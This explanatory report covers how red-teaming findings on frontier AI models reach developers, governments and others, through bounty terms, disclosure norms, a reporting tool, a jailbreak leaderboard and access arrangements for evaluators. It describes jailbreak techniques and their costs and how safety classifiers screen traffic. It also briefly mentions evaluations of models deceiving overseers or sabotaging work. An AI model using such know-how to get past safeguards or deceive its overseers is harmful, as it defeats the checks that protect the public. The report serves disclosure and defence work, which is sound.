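# How Findings from Adversarial Testing of Frontier AI Models Reach Governments and Third Parties

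## What adversarial testing finds and who needs to know

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to make an AI model do what it should not, in order to find its weaknesses. Its main targets are frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The companies that build these models test them, as do invited evaluators, independent researchers and government institutes. Their findings can matter to people who had no part in the test, such as another company whose model has the same flaw, a security firm that defends banks, or an official who has to judge whether a danger to the country has grown. Often the findings never reach them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting flaws in AI and concluded that people make no report,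 leave out critical information or fail to reach the parties concerned.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A developer, the company that trains and releases a model, normally uses several defences against dangerous requests. It trains the model to refuse them. It adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. It can also restrict access to users it has vetted and search past conversations for signs of misuse. No single defence is perfect, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but an attacker has to get past all of them.

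Classifiers do much of this work, and they use computing power on every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a design that limits how much they use. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing power, screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go on to a slower, more accurate classifier. The system flagged about one exchange in 2,000 on ordinary customer traffic.

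Developers choose how cautious to make a classifier. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic had the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band of harmless but blocked requests the safety margin. Someone can therefore get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, if the request that got through was in the safety margin.

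A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works on only a few. The difference matters because causing serious harm usually takes several steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help the attacker with only some of them.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber). Cunningham and colleagues define the term as consistent success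 on a majority of the target questions in one domain, but their headline result uses a stricter test. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on their final system, nobody got answers to all eight target questions about weapons in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. An attack that got six answers would be universal under their definition but would not contradict that result.

Method and effort matter at least as much as the definition. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Timm and colleagues reported in July that they had found none in the same model. The two results need not conflict, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, a kind that UK AISI had developed in February, and OpenAI may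 have changed the safeguards in the meantime. Still, a reader who saw only one of the results would have a very different idea of GPT-5.5 depending on which one it was.

### Three kinds of finding

Findings about frontier AI models concern what a model can do without its safeguards, how well the safeguards resist attack, or what misuse people have seen in practice.

Anthropic's recent releases show how much safeguards can change a model's test results, because the company sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and goes to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The first pair came out in June, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest in November. At the June release, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced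 attackers, and on cyber tests it scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the same underlying model, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected cyber requests and handed them to that older model.

Developers use capability findings to decide how strong their safeguards have to be. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for the September models that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Security firms can use capability findings to see which attacks will soon take less skill. Governments can learn what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole a copy of the model. Test scores are only a partial measure of risk because,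 as the think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, nobody can safely reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis in a test.

Resistance to attack varies widely between developers. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques and another 500 with expert guidance, then tested them on four flagship models. In the random set, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. In the expert-guided set, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the jailbreaks were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

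A developer can use a result like this to identify what needs fixing. A government can use it to see whether the public can in practice reach a capability that the developer meant to block. The weakest model probably matters most for this purpose, since an attacker refused by one model can try another. A security firm learns less from the result, mainly which models attackers could easily be using.

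Getting past a model's safeguards also doesn't guarantee a dangerous answer, because the jailbreak itself can make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's performance on a set of hard science questions. Both hid the request in scattered fragments and had the model disguise its answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

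Evidence of actual misuse comes largely from developers, who hold the records of what their customers did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, draws on a year of investigations into attackers who used AI. It sorts the attacks by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and some of the results went into Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. This is probably the most useful kind of finding for a security firm, which may meet the same attacks on its clients' networks. A developer learns which safeguards real attackers get round, and a government may learn who is attacking and how. But a developer can report only the misuse it noticed on its own service, so the evidence leaves out attackers who hid well or ran a downloadable model on their own machines.

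### Who is involved, and how findings move

Developers know the most, since they see a model before its release and how it is used afterwards. Cloud companies resell models that others built. For example, customers can use Claude through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI themselves, so any of them may be a developer's business partner, competitor and tester at once. A report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026.

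Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety work using access the developer gives them. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1, is one. Independent researchers have no such arrangement and usually work with what any customer can buy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of UK AISI, and developers have let both test models before release. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member.

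In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that only governments should receive details of how a developer trains its models, because those details are commercially sensitive. Test results, incidents and descriptions of safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some themselves. The paper also expected governments to be able to keep the material secret, understand it and act on it, an ability it called a new "muscle" that they would have to develop.

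People often use "sharing", "reporting" and "response" interchangeably for what happens next. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes them as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
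| Direction | Many ways, among all who take part | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and affected parties |

When a researcher tells a developer about a jailbreak and the developer warns its competitors, they are sharing information. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to break into a hospital's network, the developer may have to notify an authority, which is called reporting. Cutting off the criminal's access and fixing the vulnerability is called response.

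Most findings from adversarial testing fall under voluntary sharing rather than required reporting. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, and an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A jailbreak that a tester finds and discloses only to the developer is a flaw and, on most readings, not an incident. Others therefore tend to learn of it only if somebody chooses to pass it on, as members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have agreed to do among themselves. The FMF warns that companies will hold back if taking part in such exchanges exposes them to reporting duties. This worry seems sound, although the FMF's members are the companies those duties would bind, which is a reason to read its case for narrow reporting rules with some care.

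### What a usable report contains

A usable report gives the exact model version, the safeguards in place during the test, how often the attack worked, what harm the model's answers would enable, and how that compares with what other tools already enable.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. But most of the forms in the survey collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Longer forms help developers fix problems faster but discourage people from reporting them.

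An invented case shows why each item matters. A researcher reports a jailbreak of a model called Heron. She tested version 4.1 on 3 March as an ordinary customer, with the developer's cyber classifier running. She asked for weaknesses in 20 programs that control water pumps, and Heron answered for 18, usually on the first try. An engineer checked the answers and found that six identified a real weakness. Two older models that anyone can download found four of those six.

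If the tester leaves out the version number, the developer tries her prompt on version 4.2, gets a refusal and closes the case, while a cloud company goes on selling 4.1. If she doesn't say which safeguards were active, nobody can tell whether the classifier failed or whether she had a vetted account with no classifier, in which case she reported a finding about capability and not a jailbreak. Without the success rate, an official cannot tell a broad jailbreak from a narrow one, because 18 answers out of 20 look the same as one lucky answer after 400 attempts. If she does not say how many answers were right, readers may count 18 weaknesses, though twelve of them would have wasted an attacker's time. Without the comparison, the report gives the impression that attackers gained six weaknesses from the jailbreak, when four were already within their reach.

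The result of the comparison also depends on when it is made. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, this would have been a serious result. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same finding represents no capability gain, meaning it adds nothing to what an attacker's other tools can do. Anthropic has a stake in this method, since comparison with weaker models was central to its defence of Fable 5, but the reasoning holds provided that somebody actually runs the other tools.

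### Detail that helps both sides

A developer also wants the prompt itself so that it can fix a jailbreak quickly. It can use the prompt to reproduce the attack and train a classifier to catch it, but an attacker who obtains the prompt can use it to carry out the attack.

Software security deals with this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Jailbreaks fit that routine less well. Timm and colleagues expect developers to block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, but they find that the underlying mechanism still works with new wording. An explanation of the mechanism may therefore stay useful to attackers long after the developer has dealt with the original prompt. Timm and colleagues published their counts, costs and general categories of technique, and gave the full transcripts only to the affected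 developers. The Frontier Model Forum also plans to share some tools and resources privately because they are too sensitive to release, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A private store of unfixed flaws is itself worth attacking. Partly for that reason, Longpre and colleagues built their reporting tool to keep no central copy of the reports.

Withholding findings also carries risks. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw. One company may then fix a flaw that remains in several others' models.

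An official can decide a good deal without the prompt, using the model version, the safeguards, the success rate, the harm and the comparison. A security firm mostly needs to know what the resulting attacks look like. But neither can repeat the test without the prompt, so both have to rely on what the tester or the developer tells them.

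## How independent researchers report jailbreaks to developers

Someone outside a company who finds a jailbreak decides whom to tell first, but has few places to report it. As late as August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, were common by then, but they covered ordinary software problems such as leaked data.

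Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for some jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude them from their programmes, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has tried to report a jailbreak to several developers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release and publishes its own comparisons. Both would gain from better terms for testers, but they have also used the reporting channels themselves.

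### Who may report, and for what reward

| Programme | Who may take part | Top reward | Non-disclosure agreement | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biological | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Yes | Agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Anyone | None | No | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
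| Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta | No programme for jailbreaks | None | – | – |

Researchers apply to join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which runs on HackerOne, a platform that handles bounties for many companies. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. To earn the full reward, they must find a new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a wide range of such questions.

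OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, with GPT-5.6 as its first target. A few weeks later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave published a complaint that bounties open for only a month or two at a time, which OpenAI's change had already partly addressed.

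Ordinary security flaws still pay much better. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top reward for one is nearly $172,000. This may be partly because a flaw that exposes customers' data harms the company directly, while a biological jailbreak mostly endangers other people.

A researcher who isn't accepted, or doesn't want to sign, has fewer choices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such a person has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This seems too strong for Anthropic, which in January 2026 had a public form for universal biological jailbreaks, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. In May, the policy for Anthropic's security bounty also gave an email address for reporting jailbreaks, although the bounty doesn't cover them. OpenAI also has a public programme, the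 *Safety Bug Bounty*, which excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix.

A reporting channel is only useful if researchers know about it and somebody reads the reports. Many of the researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that they had to contact people on the right team personally before a finding got attention, and few outsiders have such contacts.

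### What participants sign

Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty programme may tell others that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose almost anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers and any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, with no time limit. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

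These terms cause the most trouble when a jailbreak works on more than one company's model. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example had jailbroken Heron in a bounty with similar terms, then found that her prompt also worked on a competitor's model. She might break the agreement by warning the competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position ambiguous under both companies' agreements, and they see no exception that would let her tell a government.

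Anthropic treats other findings differently. In its security bounty, it supports researchers' right to publish flaws once they have agreed the timing with the company, and promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other organisations. It takes the same approach in its programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which it opened on HackerOne after the US government restricted the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic and report it to other affected developers.

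Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes to outside pressure. The dispute over Fable 5 concerned cyber jailbreaks, so Anthropic needed a credible process for those. The timing fits, but there is also a safety reason for treating biology more strictly. If a jailbroken model reveals a software weakness, that information loses most of its value once the software's maker fixes it, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. This justifies more secrecy about the model's answers, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding a jailbreak from another developer whose model is also vulnerable to it.

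### Who grades the report

The developer decides how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and has sole discretion over the result. OpenAI awards smaller sums for partial successes at its own discretion.

A developer has a reason to give jailbreak reports low severity grades, because once it admits to a universal jailbreak it can no longer advertise that its model withstood attack. But it also has the best information about its own safeguards, and someone has to reject the many weak reports that a cash prize attracts. A published rubric would let outsiders judge whether a low grade reflects a weak report or the developer's self-interest. Even well-connected testers have little influence over what developers decide. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen but dispute the severity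 of findings, set the timetable for fixes on their own and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

What the public hears about a bounty also depends on the developer. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic ran a bounty in which participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks and no universal one, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty programme that tests jailbreaks on many companies' models, had counted eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 by the time of the June dispute, according to its *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. Both organisations have something to promote, and both counts may be correct under different definitions. Without the prompts or a common rubric, an outsider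 can't tell whether 0DIN's eleven were serious.

### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Google runs a bounty program for its AI products. Longpre and colleagues found that it sorts attacks that use prompts into four categories and accepts three of them. Google asks people to report prohibited content through the reporting buttons in its products instead. Its stated reason, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

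Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that fixes can be quick, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the reporting buttons. One lets the user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but nobody acknowledges the report. Another opens a form for illegal content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, which an engineer would need to know.

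OpenAI once made an argument much like Google's. In 2024 it said on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its security bounty, that model safety problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It now pays $50,000 for one kind of jailbreak. Google may well be right that the underlying weakness takes years to fix. That is a reason not to promise quick repairs, or perhaps not to pay for every report, but it is a weak reason to have no proper way of receiving reports, since Google can't start long-term work on a jailbreak it hasn't heard of.

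xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, tells people to send model problems to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The message contained screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Only an automated reply came back.

This is one side's account of a single case, and someone at xAI may have read the message and acted on it. But a researcher who gets no reply doesn't know whether a fix is coming, and so can't judge how long to wait before warning anyone else.

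Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one cause of such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's written record of a known risk could later help victims prove negligence, which gives the company a reason not to acknowledge reports. But nothing in the xAI case points to this motive in particular, and a small or badly organised safety team would produce the same silence.

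### Legal protection for the finder

Trying to get dangerous answers from a model breaks most developers' usage policies, so a researcher who does it risks losing access and, in principle, being sued. Security researchers have long faced a similar problem, and many companies now offer them a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow certain rules.

Anthropic makes this promise in its security bounty policy. Researchers must act in good faith, avoid causing harm, and exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. Anthropic alone decides whether they have complied. Because the bounty excludes jailbreaks, it's unclear whether the promise protects someone who sends one to the email address in the same policy.

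Joining the biological bounty removes much of the legal doubt, since Anthropic authorises participants to attack the model it provides, but they must sign a secrecy agreement. Researchers who don't join remain free to publish but have less legal protection. A safe harbour that explicitly covered jailbreaks would let researchers test models with legal protection without having to sign such an agreement.

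However, no company can protect researchers from criminal law. If a model produces sexual images of children, keeping the evidence may be an offence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this.

### Coordinated disclosure, and how well it fits

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt the system that software security has used for decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. People who find a flaw can go to CERT/CC when they don't know which companies it affects, or when a company won't answer. CERT/CC reviews the report and contacts every affected company. The companies then keep the flaw secret for a limited period, traditionally a few months, while they prepare fixes. Afterwards CERT/CC publishes a note describing the flaw,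 so no single company can keep it secret forever. CERT/CC can also assign a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that customers use to check whether their own software needs an update.

Withholding details of a flaw until it is fixed assumes that a fix exists. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw by replacing the faulty lines of code, but a jailbreak has no such lines to replace. The developer can train the model further or teach a classifier to recognise the attack, but a new wording may still get through, and a stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests. This makes it hard to tell when a jailbreak is fixed and its details are safe to publish. A set deadline would stop a developer from delaying publication forever, but the details might still be useful to an attacker on that date.

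In another respect, jailbreaks are easier to deal with than software flaws. Software makers have to wait for customers to install an update, which many are slow to do, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once. Developers can't do this for models that people have downloaded, because they have no access to those copies.

Jailbreaks also often transfer from one model to others. Software security has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but their makers can look up whether they use it. With a jailbreak, someone has to try the prompt on each model, and the results may change with the next update. This makes a coordinator more useful but the secrecy period harder to set. If three developers strengthen their safeguards within a week and a fourth doesn't answer, publishing the jailbreak puts the public at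 risk through the fourth company's model, but waiting lets that company decide when everyone else learns of the problem.

Publishing a jailbreak also serves a different purpose from publishing a software flaw. Customers need to hear about a software flaw so that they can install the repair, but chatbot users have nothing to install. The people who can act on news of a jailbreak are officials, competing developers and businesses choosing a supplier, and most of them don't need the prompt. CERT/CC's method of contacting everyone affected therefore suits jailbreaks better than its practice of publishing a technical description at the end.

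### FLARE-AI and a clearing house

Security experts at Carnegie Mellon have worked to adapt flaw reporting to AI. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants at a 2024 workshop called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes run by developers and better infrastructure for passing reports on. Longpre and other participants developed these proposals in a 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure. Some of the same researchers had already argued for legal protection for good-faith testing, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026).

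In July 2026 the group released FLARE-AI, a free tool that builds a single report for many recipients. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool directs the reporter to the authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields, or up to thirty for a full account. The tool then produces a standard file and suggests developers, government agencies and databases that should have it. The reporter chooses who receives the file, or downloads it without sending it to anyone.

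Researchers can report a jailbreak to CERT/CC, whose experts review the report and arrange disclosure among affected companies if they think it warranted. This saves the researcher from filling in a separate form for each company, which Zhu and colleagues estimate could take a day or more for a dozen organisations.

At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can't make a developer respond or pay. A researcher who had found a jailbreak through one of the biological bounties probably couldn't report it through FLARE-AI without the developer's permission.

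Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks all year round and check submitters' identities. It would grade every report on one rubric, with outside specialists judging whether the models' answers were actually dangerous. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for fixes, finders could publish an account of their work and collect a reward funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

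A clearing house that graded reports consistently and notified developers at the same time would solve problems that no single developer's bounty can. But it would be the kind of central store that Longpre and colleagues avoided building, and it would hold working attacks on the most capable models. If developers fund the rewards, they could threaten to leave when they dislike a grade. A company that ignores reports sent to its own safety inbox may also never join.

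Developers could make some of the changes without waiting for a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. They also want agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe the jailbreak in general terms after a fix or a set period, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers.

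### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, released in July 2026, shows how much a tester can publish without giving away an attack. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. To save money, they tested in stages. They first tried each jailbreak on a sample of eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on half, they tried it on another 24, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tested it on all 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72.

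An AI model graded the answers. When people checked 600 of its judgements, they agreed with 89%. The model had missed nearly a quarter of the successful attacks but counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the published number of universal jailbreaks may be too low.

The testers found universal jailbreaks only for Grok and Gemini. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker using the same tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The average cost for Grok was $58 across all domains and $24 for cyber requests alone.

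These sums are useful for comparing models, but they don't give the price a real attacker would pay. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and the testers didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. The maximum answer length also varied between models, but this probably made little difference to the comparison, since fewer than 0.1% of answers under the shortest limit may have been cut off.

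Before publication, Timm and colleagues sent an unredacted report to frontier developers so that they could correct mistakes and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers can request the report. Findings from a leaderboard can therefore reach officials and competitors, while the current terms of the biological bounties do not let participants share their findings this way. The leaderboard also puts public pressure on the weakest developers, including two that have no bounty for jailbreaks. A lone researcher with one finding would struggle to do the same without FAR.AI's contacts at the companies and its staff and money for several hundred thousand test prompts.

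### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep parts of a jailbreak secret. Attackers could use the prompt or its mechanism. A developer would also find it harder to give outsiders its test questions if they could publish them, since other people could then prepare attacks that pass the test. A paid, private channel also gives finders an alternative to selling jailbreaks on a black market, a risk that Anthropic has raised, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

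The current agreements cover much more than this, since they also let a developer withhold the fact that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took. Publishing these facts gives attackers some help, since they can use FAR.AI's leaderboard to choose which models to try first. But an attacker who can find a universal jailbreak for $58 hardly needs that help, while an official or a business customer may have no other way to learn of the weakness.

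The agreements may also drive away some of the people they are meant to manage. Many of the comments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave collected from an online forum for programmers were objections to OpenAI's terms, and one person with a strong interest in the subject thought a non-disclosure agreement was a lot to ask. This small set of comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. Testers who do stay away can still post their jailbreaks on social media, where the developer and attackers see them at the same time.

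A ban on telling other affected developers is the hardest restriction to defend on safety grounds, because it leaves the decision to warn them to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI can pass on a warning, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share such information, but xAI isn't a member. A biological jailbreak is dangerous if malicious people get it, but another developer's safety team already guards against the same attacks and would need the prompt to test whether its own model is vulnerable.

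## What hired evaluators may see, publish and pass on

Outside evaluators work under an agreement with the developer and see much more than bounty participants. They sometimes get access to unreleased models and internal reports. In exchange, they accept limits on what they may publish. Some take no money from the developer, so "hired" describes them only loosely.

### How an evaluation works

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what to study, often a model the developer is about to release. According to OpenAI, outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, using their own methods. For GPT-5, they tested whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems, among other things. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, OpenAI said that testers of o3 had received both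 early versions and the final release candidates. Access to the final candidates matters because a developer can change a model late in training, and results for an early version may no longer hold.

Evaluators also need enough time. The non-profit METR had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier OpenAI model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that o3 would have performed better if more effort had gone into the testing. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

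Some evaluators review the developer's own assessment of its models. Anthropic publishes such assessments with parts removed, as in its August *Risk Report* (2026), and gives reviewers a fuller version. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological part of the previous report, from February. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

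An evaluator can also study several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before they answer.

Developers worry about confidentiality partly because evaluators work with their competitors and partly because someone might hack an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses.

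The developer usually reads the evaluator's draft before publication. Until recently, Anthropic could block a METR review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed some wording and the method of an experiment, but none of their conclusions.

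A veto can influence a review even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator may soften the draft to avoid it. This review shows little sign of that. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards.

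### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff roughly the access that its own risk assessment team has. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions, with evidence and reasons.

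The six METR evaluators have Anthropic computers, desks and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It withholds customer data and legally privileged material. It also usually withholds the design of its models, because the design would be valuable to a competitor if it leaked and Anthropic considers it rarely relevant to risk, but staff can approve exceptions. The evaluators can't share what they learn with the rest of METR.

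Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories they agreed on in advance. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories. METR may then say publicly whether it considers the removal justified and how much access it had.

Anthropic has three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards.

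| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Publication | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | What Anthropic selects for a narrow study | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anything, since it must approve the text |
| Anthropic, second tier | More than in the first tier | No approval needed | Information in agreed categories |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees | No approval needed | Information in agreed categories |
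| OpenAI's embedded assessors | What falls within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information |

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive people or secretly work against them. Its *Scheming research* lists a July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception and sabotage and included pre-release versions. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

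OpenAI uses four organisations, so it depends less on one group's judgement than Anthropic does at its highest tier. But each of the four works within an agreed scope and may have to ask before following up something unexpected. An evaluator with access like an employee's can follow it up without asking.

OpenAI's power to remove "confidential information" also looks broader than Anthropic's agreed categories, because most of what a company knows about its unreleased models is confidential. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Anthropic has the final say on what its categories cover. Delays are also a concern, because if an evaluator agrees to wait a month before publishing a finding about a new model, customers may already be using the model when they learn of the problem.

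### Going to a government

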